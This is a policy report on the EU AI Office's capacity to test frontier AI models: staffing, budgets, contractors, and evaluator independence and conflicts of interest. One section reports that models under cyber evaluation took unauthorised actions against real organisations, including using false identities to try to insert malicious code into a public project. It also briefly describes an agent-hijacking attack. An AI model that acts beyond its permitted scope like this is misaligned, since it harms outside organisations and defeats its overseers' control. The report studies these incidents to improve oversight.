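Evaluators can save money by setting a low token budget, but this lowers the scores. AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and says that the limit understates the models' capabilities. A law that required outside evaluation without specifying how much effort it must involve could therefore lead to cheap tests with falsely reassuring results.

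### What consent allows

Voluntary testing can work well. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system was built. CAISI later found two previously unknown security flaws, which it at first thought were useless to an attacker. After more work, it combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. This is OpenAI's own account, but a company has little reason to invent such a flaw in its product.

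A less willing company can allow a shorter test or none at all. The EU's 2026 attempt to get access to Anthropic's Mythos models shows how long negotiations can take.

Anthropic first gave access to Mythos Preview in April to a limited group, mostly American companies, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. AISI was the only non-American body known to have had access by early June, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

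On 11 May, a Commission spokesperson said that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet led to concrete talks about access. OpenAI had offered access to its new model on its own initiative (tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*). The EU obtained OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber the same month, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*.

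By 1 June Anthropic had made an offer to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the two sides still had to agree terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while the agency used the model. The American government also had to approve the arrangement. StartupCafe's report cites people close to the talks as saying Washington initially opposed sharing the model with other governments.

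ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that access followed five months of negotiations and that the agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

The delay in access is weak evidence about the Commission's powers under the AI Act, because the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August. It is also doubtful whether the limited release in April placed Mythos Preview on the EU market. ENISA, which eventually got access, does not enforce those rules. Its tests may help the EU defend its networks without showing whether Anthropic complies with the Act.

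Testing Mythos Preview required Anthropic's consent, because neither Britain nor the EU could compel the company to provide access. Britain had access before the model's release, while the EU waited months. A foreign government with no role under the AI Act also had a say in whether a European agency could test the model.

### When tests reach real organisations

Evaluators can also cause harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that models under test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet.

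AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the unauthorised activity, which had begun three days earlier.

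AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also turned off the companies' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI acknowledges that it did not specifically forbid other uses of the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

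AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were less capable, and says it was too slow to reconsider. It also had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, so it relied on general security monitoring to notice the problem.

The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its own cyber evaluations. A third party's testing environment was misconfigured and still connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security. These incidents and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents show that companies and outside evaluators were making similar mistakes.

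In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations. Some outside testing of its models continued. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, carried out in partnership and dated 22 September. The halt was a sensible precaution, but it removed outside scrutiny in the area where the models had just caused trouble. A signatory of the Code that released a more capable model during such a halt would have difficulty using the exemption for failing to find an evaluator, because it would have chosen to stop testing.

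The Code requires evaluators to have appropriate information security, and Charnock and colleagues mainly discuss the danger that an evaluator might leak secrets or misuse the model. The incidents show that evaluators also have to protect the outside world from the model they are testing. This is hardest with the versions that give the most informative results, because the company has removed their safeguards and the evaluator's own controls may be the only barrier left.

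AISI has since begun to add detailed controls on network traffic, live monitoring that can block a model's actions, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Mathur notes that AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. This is safer but slightly less realistic, since real attackers can look things up and download tools. A small laboratory would need much of the same protection before a company could responsibly give it a model without safeguards, and building that protection takes security engineers as well as people who can design tests.

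## Staff, money and skills at the EU AI Office

The AI Office can test models itself only if it employs people who know how to do it. Most of this work falls to AI Safety (A3), one of the Office's six units. Regulation and Compliance (A2) contributes to investigations and sanctions. The other units work on areas such as research and international relations, so the Office's total headcount is a poor measure of how much testing it can do.

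### How many people there are

A3 had 36 or 37 people in the summer of 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 on 28 July. Politico reported 37 a few days later, according to *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026), a Greek summary of the Politico article. A2 and A3 together had 71 staff at about the same time (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*), so A2 had 34 or 35. These are the most recent published counts.

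Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, had given a higher figure in June. Answering a Polish member of the European Parliament, she said the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A few people may have left in between, or the Commission may have counted trainees and staff on loan whom the journalists left out.

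Virkkunen added that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If she meant the safety unit, and the proportion has not changed, at least 19 of its 37 members have technical backgrounds. The number who run tests could be lower, because some technical staff may spend most of their time reading company reports.

The Office as a whole has grown more slowly than the Commission first announced. In May 2024, the Commission said that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work the following month (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). It had about 100 a year later (Kroet, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, 2025) and more than 125 in September 2025 (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). Virkkunen's answer of June 2026 is the first sign that the Office had reached the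 original figure.

The European Commission expected to fill about 40 posts at the AI Office during 2027, mainly in A2 and A3, according to *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants that closed on 8 September. The Associated Press reported at the end of July that the Office was expanding by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. These were probably the same posts, in which case none of those people had been hired by then.

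The Commission is looking for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, so not all of the new staff will test models. It has not said how many of each it wants or how it will divide them between the two units. It reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, which depends on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034.

The AI Office's budget has been tight from the start. When the Commission planned the Office in early 2024, it wanted to bring in 80 people from elsewhere and transfer 20 of its own staff. It told national diplomats that the EU's 2021 to 2027 budget contained no additional financing for this, according to Euronews (2024). Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how the Commission would redistribute its funds and wanted assurance that the Office would have enough staff.

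### Why the posts are hard to fill

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring technical staff. Transformer found AI Office jobs advertised in 2025 at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year, and the EU's rigid pay scales leave managers little room to offer more.

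The EU can pay more by recruiting at a higher grade. In the autumn of 2026, its recruitment office ran a competition for 240 AI specialists and 254 cybersecurity specialists, with pay starting at €8,911, presumably per month (insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*). In December 2024, the Commission offered legal and policy officers for the AI Office less than that, about €4,100 to €8,600 a month (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds*, 2024). However, the competition serves EU bodies in general, so the AI Office will have to compete with the others for the people who pass.

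Recruitment is also slow. To get one of the posts planned for 2027, a candidate has to fill in the Commission's form, register separately in an EU-wide database, pass a multiple-choice test and do well in an interview. Someone who applied in August 2026 might start in January 2027 or in December. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. (The institute helps fund Transformer's publisher.)

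Applicants for these posts must be citizens of an EU country, which excludes many specialists. A Canadian who tests models for a laboratory in Paris, for example, could not apply without also holding EU citizenship. The Commission says that EU institutions can employ people from elsewhere under certain conditions, but it has reason to be careful about doing so. In 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after politicians, including the French president, objected.

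Transformer also reported pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. This appears to be more a preference than a rule. In *Make a difference* (2026), an advertisement for an assistant in A2, the European Commission encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries but says it reserves no posts for them and recruits on merit. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, also doubted there was any formal requirement and suspected an implicit political wish for variety.

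Even with better pay and faster hiring, the Office would have few candidates to choose from. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that Europe has few AI specialists of its own and that many move to the United States or prefer cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. Even fewer are qualified to test AI models, because the Office needs people who understand both language models and a particular danger, such as biological weapons.

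A3 had no permanent head for its first year and a half. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole Office, stood in until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The post of lead scientific adviser, which is meant to focus on testing models, stayed empty for longer. Applications closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce an appointment until 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began.

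It is hard to say how much these vacancies contributed to the shortage of testers. The unit recruited well-qualified people and helped to produce the Code of Practice while it had no permanent head. But its temporary head also ran the rest of the Office, and so cannot have had much time to recruit specialists or plan a test programme.

### The Commission's case

The Commission has made several strong appointments. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, was the first member of the safety unit. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Commission says its new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is an Oxford professor known for his work on verifying and controlling AI systems.

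Keeping such people is also difficult. Wout Schellaert, who had worked on safety evaluations as an OpenAI contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and had left by the summer of 2026. Transformer found that at least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025. A few departures matter a great deal in a unit this size because one person may be its only expert on a subject.

Delescluse is a long-serving Commission official with a doctorate in neuroscience, whose earlier work included telecoms policy and mobile roaming charges. He has no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal's summary of Politico's article. This matters less for the head of a unit than for the people who design its tests, but it means the unit depends on its technical staff for judgements about methods.

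At an event in London in early 2026, Delescluse described an approach that needs fewer testers. He said that the Commission could push companies to use state-of-the-art methods and was already talking to most of them. It would turn to formal requests, access to models and fines only where necessary. Virkkunen also said that the cybersecurity agency ENISA supports the Commission's digital department.

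It is reasonable for the AI Office to review companies' tests rather than repeat them all, just as bank supervisors do not recalculate every loan. This reduces the number of tests the Office has to run, but its staff still need the same skill. An official who has never tried to get a model past its safeguards will find it difficult to judge whether a company tried hard enough.

### Comparison with Britain's AI Security Institute

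The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the closest public counterpart to A3. Its *Expression of Interest* describes it as the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world, and nothing known about A3 contradicts this.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140, with about 40 in A3 (mid-2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Technical staff | More than half of A3 | About 90 |
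| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million to begin with |
| Pay | Fixed EU scales | Can exceed normal civil service pay |
| Nationality | EU citizenship, with limited exceptions | Almost any, for many technical jobs |
| Access to models | Can demand it under Article 92 | By agreement with the company |
| Power to fine companies | Yes | No |

The staff and funding figures for AISI and the €46.5 million for the AI Office come from Transformer, which took the two sums from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The sums are only roughly comparable, because it is unclear what period either covers. More recently, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put the budget of the American government's testing centre at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of that of Britain's AISI, which would make AISI's annual budget around $80 million.

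Technical staff make up a larger share of A3 than of AISI, where they are 36% of the total. But AISI has 90 of them, far more than A3, so they can specialise. For example, one group can spend months on cyber ranges while others work on biology. A3 has at most about 40 people in total, including lawyers and policy officers.

AISI was able to grow faster partly because the British government freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that this let it work like a start-up inside government. It has also recruited well-known people from industry, such as Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain wants the AI Office to try something similar, with competitive pay, secure contracts and direct lines of communication.

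AISI tests by agreement and enforces no law, so it can choose its projects and skip a model when it is busy. Its staff also do not have to prepare evidence that would survive a challenge in court. A3 needs people for tasks that AISI does not have, so its 37 staff probably do less testing than the same number would at AISI.

### The call for 200

In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the AI Act, asked the Commission to raise A2 and A3 to more than 200 staff by the end of 2025 (Voss 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). He counted about 85 people in the whole Office at the time, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the Act.

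One of Voss's reasons was that Britain's institute had more than 150 staff, five times as many as the EU had working on the Act, although Britain had no comparable law to enforce. In December 2023 the Commission had also promised 80 additional staff for the Act, but it seemed to have spread them across other tasks. Important documents were late, including a template for companies to describe their training data. He also thought that most of the new staff should work on the most advanced models, because supervising them takes expertise in every systemic risk as well as in markets and law.

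Voss appears to have taken his figure of 200 from the size of the team Virkkunen had promised for enforcing the Digital Services Act. He wanted the same ambition for AI. The comparison helps show what the Commission can do when it treats a law as a priority, but it is a weaker basis for estimating how many people AI supervision needs, since Voss did not calculate the work involved.

The Commission fell far short of his target. Units A2 and A3 had 71 people seven months after his deadline, and would have about 111 at the end of 2027 if every planned post were filled and nobody left.

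### More work since the Omnibus

While the Office was looking for staff, the EU gave it more work. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, strengthened the Office's role in supervising AI systems as well as models. The part of the package that amends the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Jackson Lewis' *Five Steps For Amended EU AI Act Compliance* (2026).

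The Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A national authority remains responsible for a bank's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. The Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, such as an assistant inside a social network.

For these products, the Office must enforce the Act's bans on harmful practices and its transparency rules, under which chatbots must tell users that they are talking to a machine. From 2 December 2026 the bans also cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The rules for high-risk systems will follow in December 2027 and August 2028, later than originally planned, which gives the Office some time to prepare.

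The European Commission says the Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These may produce valuable leads about badly tested models, but staff have to read every message, including the many that will have nothing to do with systemic risk.

Much of the new work seems to fall to A2, which advertised in July for an assistant to help recruit staff for that work. But A2 and A3 draw on the same 40 posts, and a complaint about sexual deepfakes will often be more politically urgent than a routine test for biological risks. If most of the new posts go to work under the Omnibus, A3 could be little larger at the end of 2027 than it is now.

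### What testing needs besides people

Besides more staff, a unit that tests models in-house needs computing power, secure facilities, tests that the companies have not seen, and access to classified government information.

The Office's computing costs depend on how it accesses a model. If it uses the provider's API, the model runs on the provider's machines, and even AISI's longest cyber tests cost only a few hundred dollars per run. If the Office demands the weights, as the July regulation allows, it has to run the model itself. That takes a cluster of expensive AI chips and engineers to operate it, and fine-tuning a large model takes even more. The Office could avoid much of this by working on the provider's infrastructure, which the regulation also permits.

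Storing the weights would be a serious responsibility, because they are among a company's most valuable secrets. In its call for applicants, the Commission is looking for specialists in AI chips, the security of model weights, and confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. The Commission evidently wants these skills in-house, but the call does not show how many such people it already has.

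Cyber tests need a different kind of facility. Testers have to build networks realistic enough to challenge the model and isolated enough to contain it, and the incidents of July 2026 showed how easily containment can fail.

ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, plan to offer a secure platform with simulated networks from the end of 2026. The platform is meant for organisations that want to use AI to defend themselves, and the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rules out using it to check whether models comply with the AI Act. A3 might still find the networks useful later, but it would need its own arrangements for access and confidentiality.

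The tests have to stay private. If the questions become public, a company may train its next model on them, by accident or on purpose, and the model's score is then a poor measure of its real behaviour. The Office therefore has to write its own questions, check them with experts and replace them as models improve. It also needs human results for comparison, because a score of 60% on a biology test is hard to interpret without knowing how a trained biologist would score.

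For biology and chemistry, the most informative questions may involve details that nobody should publish. The people who write these questions and grade the answers need to know which details would help an attacker. National defence laboratories and intelligence services hold some of that knowledge, and the Office would need staff with security clearance to use it. The same is true of some offensive cyber techniques. AISI has an advantage because it is part of a national government and can work with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. The Office has to build such relationships with 27 governments, some of which will be reluctant to share.

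The Commission has put out a tender worth about €9 million for outside help, and it plans to support a separate European evaluation capacity from 2027.

### How many testers would be enough?

The Office can estimate how many people it would need to test every new model with systemic risk by multiplying the number of releases in a year by the number of risk areas and the person-weeks each test takes, then dividing by the weeks one tester works in a year.

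Suppose companies release 20 such models a year, for example two each from ten companies, and the Office tests each one for the four risks in the Code of Practice. If three people spend four weeks on each risk (the Code gives 20 business days as an example), each risk takes 12 person-weeks and each model takes 48. Testing all 20 models then takes 960 person-weeks a year. That requires about 22 full-time testers, each working 44 weeks a year after holidays and training.

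All of these inputs except the number of risks are assumptions. The effort per test is the least certain, because evaluators rarely publish how many people worked on a test. Other assumptions give the following results.

| Scenario | Releases a year | Risk areas | Person-weeks per test | Total person-weeks | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate | 20 | 4 | 12 | 960 | 22 |
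| Quick tests (two people, three weeks) | 20 | 4 | 6 | 480 | 11 |
| Thorough tests (six people, four weeks) | 20 | 4 | 24 | 1,920 | 44 |
| Thorough tests of the main new models only | 8 | 4 | 24 | 768 | 17 |
| Many more companies | 60 | 4 | 12 | 2,880 | 65 |
| A few thorough tests where there is cause for concern | 4 | 1 | 24 | 96 | 2 |

The workload in the basic estimate is less manageable than A3's staff of 37 suggests. If about 20 of them are technical and spend half their time on hands-on testing, the unit has the equivalent of ten full-time testers. That would provide 440 person-weeks a year, enough for full tests of nine models. The technical staff's other time goes on company reports, incident notifications, requests for information and advice to colleagues.

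The new posts would narrow the gap without closing it. If A3 gets 20 of them and half go to technical staff who divide their time in the same way, it could test nearly 14 models a year. On the same assumptions, AISI's 90 technical staff could test 41. AISI also does a lot of research, so its real capacity is probably lower.

The estimate is also optimistic because it leaves out the time needed to create tests. AISI took five months to build a single cyber range. If preparing and updating tests takes as much work as running them, the basic estimate doubles to 44 people. It also assumes that any tester can run any test, but a biologist cannot take over a cyber test when colleagues are busy.

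Companies do not release models evenly through the year. If four companies launched new models in the same month and the Office wanted results within four weeks, it would need 12 people for each of four risks, or 48 in all, more than twice the average number needed over the year. With fewer people, it would have to delay some tests until long after the models were on sale.

Some of the work could be cheaper than this. Automated tests can run overnight, a later version of a model may need only a partial retest, and the Office could skip a risk that a good outside laboratory had just examined. These savings depend on having reliable tests and trusted laboratories.

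A3 is therefore large enough for its role under the Act, which is to test a model when something seems wrong. Four thorough tests a year, each of a single risk, would occupy about two people. If the law instead required the Office to test every model with systemic risk, then on the basic estimate A3 would need either at least twice its present testing capacity or outside experts to do much of the work.

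## Contractors and the supply of qualified evaluators

The AI Office can pay other organisations for tests, tools and advice, rather than doing all its testing with its own staff. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice need outside testers too. The Office and these companies depend on the same small group of specialists, many of whom have ties to AI companies.

### The €9 million tender

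In the summer of 2025, the Commission invited bids for contracts worth up to €9.08 million to help the AI Office supervise general-purpose models. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and bids were due by 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The Commission divided the work into six lots that organisations could bid for separately. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the value of each lot.

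| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing models that act as agents | €1.08 million |

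The first four lots match the four risks that every signatory of the Code must consider.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes similar tasks for each of the five risks. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to produce scenarios, thresholds and a risk model, which describes how an AI model could contribute to harm. For biology, a scenario might follow someone with some laboratory training from choosing a pathogen to growing it. The threshold might be the point at which a language model's help makes success much more likely.

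The contractor then develops new tests that remain private to the Commission. It also fits existing public tests into the same framework and writes a standard procedure and a reporting template.

On request, the contractor carries out more demanding evaluations, such as red-teaming or uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. It also briefs the Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing methods.

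FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium that won the first lot. The other members are SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. They have three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for threat expertise, and Equistamp for test engineering. FAR.AI says the work will take three years and include assessments of frontier models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026).

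SecureBio (2026) plans to give the Commission some of its existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and to write new ones for threats that current tests miss. It will also measure how well human experts do, for comparison.

The consultancy Technopolis Group will be developing risk models and tests for sociotechnical risks until the end of 2028. Its partners include the research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. FAR.AI also does red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. It is harder to establish who leads that lot, or who won the lots on cyberattacks, loss of control and software.

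SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, complained that AI tenders usually go to the same consultants, who know the paperwork well but not AI. But specialists won the first lot. Technopolis is closer to the kind of firm he had in mind, although it had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code and has technical partners. SamuelK also advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to bid with a partner, which may help explain why small specialist groups take part through consortia.

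### What the contracts leave to the Office

If a specialist costs €120,000 a year including overheads, the €1.8 million for the first lot pays for five people for three years. If the other contracts also run for three years, the four lots that match the Code's risks pay for a total of about 19 people.

The contractors will spend much of their time on workshops, briefings and developing new tests. If they spend a third of their time testing models, they can do about 280 person-weeks of testing a year, enough to fully test about six models at the 48 person-weeks per model assumed in the previous section. The Office's safety unit might test nearly 14 more after its planned expansion, which would roughly cover the 20 releases a year in the basic estimate. This leaves very little margin for error, and it assumes that the Office fills its new posts and that the contractors have the right mix of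 skills.

Contractors have none of the Commission's powers. A contractor can report that Tern, the model in the earlier examples, gives real help with growing a pathogen, but the Office has to decide whether that help creates a serious risk at EU level and be able to defend its decision in court.

The Office also needs enough expertise to judge the contractors' work, as it does with companies' own tests. Without that expertise, it would depend on the contractor as much as it would otherwise have depended on the company.

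If a contractor tests a model under Article 92, the Commission presumably has to apply its independence rules for experts, which include reviewing recent contracts with providers. This could soon cause practical problems. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI shortly before the model's release in September 2026, so the Commission would have to consider that work if it wanted SecureBio to examine an OpenAI model in early 2027.

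### Scoring the evaluators that companies hire

The Code requires outside evaluators to be "adequately qualified" and independent, but a company and the AI Office may disagree about whether a laboratory meets this standard. The Office has therefore begun to develop a system for scoring evaluators. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises the report.

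The proposed criteria resemble those in the Code: expertise in the risk, skill in evaluating models, and freedom from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

Participants mostly welcomed the proposal but had questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied during the workshop and in the report. It describes the report as its current view and may revise it as the field develops.

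Financial independence is difficult to score because the share of income an evaluator receives from a developer can understate its dependence on that developer. Suppose that Marram, the company that develops Tern, is choosing between a small laboratory that earns €1.2 million of its €2 million annual income from Marram and a consultancy that earns €5 million of its €1 billion from Marram. A criterion based only on share of income would rate the consultancy as much more independent, because Marram provides 0.5% of its income, compared with 60% of the laboratory's. But if the consultancy also earns money by installing Tern for its clients, a bad test result could cost it far more than €5 million.

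The Office also has to decide how to combine the scores. If it adds them up, an excellent biology laboratory under Marram's control could get the same total as a moderately skilled independent laboratory. A separate minimum for each criterion would prevent this but leave fewer eligible evaluators.

A scoring system could make the Code's exemption for a failed search harder to abuse. Marram could not easily claim that it had found nobody if a laboratory with a high score had offered to do the work. This depends on how much of the system the Office makes public. The Office says it aims to communicate "(parts of)" the system, perhaps because evaluators might arrange their contracts to suit the formula if all of it were published. But any criteria it withholds would be hard for evaluators to meet.

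The scores would not automatically apply to the experts the European Commission appoints, because the Commission excluded those experts from the workshop's scope. A laboratory might therefore qualify to test Tern for Marram but not for the Commission.

The AI Office plans to hold a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's for an extended period. The workshop will also cover evaluators' qualifications. The European Commission asks whether these evaluators should have public qualification tiers and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade them.

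It also raises the question of how to count work that evaluators cannot publish. Counting only published work would make an evaluator who has tested many models under confidentiality agreements look inexperienced, but to count confidential work as well, the Office would need a way to check it, probably with help from the companies that hold the results.

### How many organisations can do the work

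Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Fathom campaigns for laws that would have independent organisations check AI companies, so he has no obvious reason to understate the supply.

The AI Office selected 20 organisations for its July workshop, and experts from 19 attended. The number of organisations that can test a model may be higher or lower. Applicants could qualify through either experience of evaluations or influential work on AI governance, so some of the 20 may never have tested a model. Applicants also had only nine days to apply, and some good laboratories may have missed the call or seen no reason to attend.

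Freedman's figure of "a few dozen" organisations allows a rough estimate of how many can evaluate each risk. If the figure means 36 and half of them test models for systemic risks, there are 18, close to the number the Office selected. If each covers one and a half of the Code's four risks on average, there are about seven organisations for each risk. If only half of those have the staff and security to handle an unreleased model without safeguards, three or four remain.

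A laboratory that spends a month testing a model and another month preparing and writing up the results can do six evaluations a year. Three or four laboratories could evaluate about 21 models a year for a given risk, barely enough for the 20 releases assumed earlier. All these inputs except Freedman's figure are guesses, but they suggest that supply is tight and could fall short at busy times even if it is sufficient over a whole year.

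The supply of qualified evaluators is probably uneven across risks. Well-known specialists include SecureBio in biology, Irregular in cybersecurity, and METR and Apollo in how models behave when given more freedom. Laboratories that specialise in testing for large-scale manipulation are harder to name. Evidence for that risk is also hard to gather, because testers may need to study how people's beliefs change over time.

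Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluations, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also act as evaluators. Including them would add people with relevant knowledge, but a university department would often need better security and more engineers before it could test an unreleased model. In a partnership like the FAR.AI consortium, academic experts could write the questions while another organisation ran the tests.

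A small British contract suggests that the market is thin. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology paid SaferAI, the only bidder, about £64,000 to review how the AI Security Institute (AISI) assesses risks, and said that there was no competition for technical reasons. This is weak evidence about the supply of testers because the contract was for a review of methods, but SaferAI also belongs to the consortium that works for the AI Office.

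### Conflicts of interest

An evaluator that depends on a company for money has a reason to avoid upsetting it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, the first arrangement of its kind. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address this possible conflict.

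Accenture is large enough that a testing fee is unlikely to matter much to it. But it has a commercial interest in customers trusting Anthropic's products, and its evaluators may find problems that reduce that trust. Accenture could reduce this conflict of interest by separating the evaluators from its sales staff and making sure the evaluators' pay doesn't depend on the result. Outsiders would still find it hard to check whether this separation worked.

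Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their products. But it needs access to unreleased models to do its work, and it has acknowledged that this access, together with the free computing power, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some people who worked on the evaluation in question also had close personal relationships with company staff, and METR shares a research centre with employees of AI laboratories. It recently introduced a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs possible bias against the skills it needs.

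The same dependence affects how much time evaluators get. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra and narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release.

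Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, attributes this to the companies' bargaining power, which lets them almost dictate the terms. He is probably right, because an evaluator that rejects four days as too few may get no time at all, and the company can still release the model. The evaluator's main protection is to publish how little time it had, as SecureBio did.

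Some organisations also work for both companies and regulators. SecureBio has tested a model for OpenAI, holds a contract with the American government's testing centre, and is developing tests for the AI Office. Working for several clients lets SecureBio use what it learns from one model to write better questions for the next. It might also help several governments quickly understand an alarming result.

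The disadvantage is that if the Commission and the companies both use the Virology Capabilities Test, both will miss any important kind of biological help that the test does not cover. The private tests should reduce this risk, provided their writers do not reuse the same ideas. SecureBio also has to keep the Commission's questions out of its work for companies, which is difficult if the same few biologists work for both.

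Technopolis supported the preparation of the Code and is now developing tools to enforce the AI Act. This gives it some reason to favour methods that fit the Code well, but that is a minor concern compared with an evaluator's dependence on the company it tests.

People also move between companies, evaluators and governments. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A biologist who left an AI company six months ago may know exactly where its tests are weak, but she may also own shares in the company or hope to return. Requiring her to sell the shares and stay out of evaluations of her former employer would remove most of the conflict of interest without wasting her knowledge by excluding her from the whole field.

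### A shortage that a duty might cure

The shortage of evaluators has been an argument against mandatory third-party testing since Microsoft raised it in 2023. But without a requirement, testing laboratories cannot be sure that companies will hire them, so they have less reason to recruit and train specialists, and the shortage persists.

Some demand for outside evaluation exists even without a legal duty. A few dozen organisations now work in the field, governments are buying tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI have said they are expanding their work with outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement a company's own testing by helping to confirm that its methods work. Companies therefore see some value in these assessments even when they oppose making them mandatory.

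Voluntary demand for evaluations is unreliable. Companies can hire evaluators for a major release, allow them a few days and ask for nothing more until the next one, but a laboratory with ten biologists has to pay them all year. A legal duty to commission evaluations would make the laboratory's income more predictable, especially if the law also set minimum terms for time and access.

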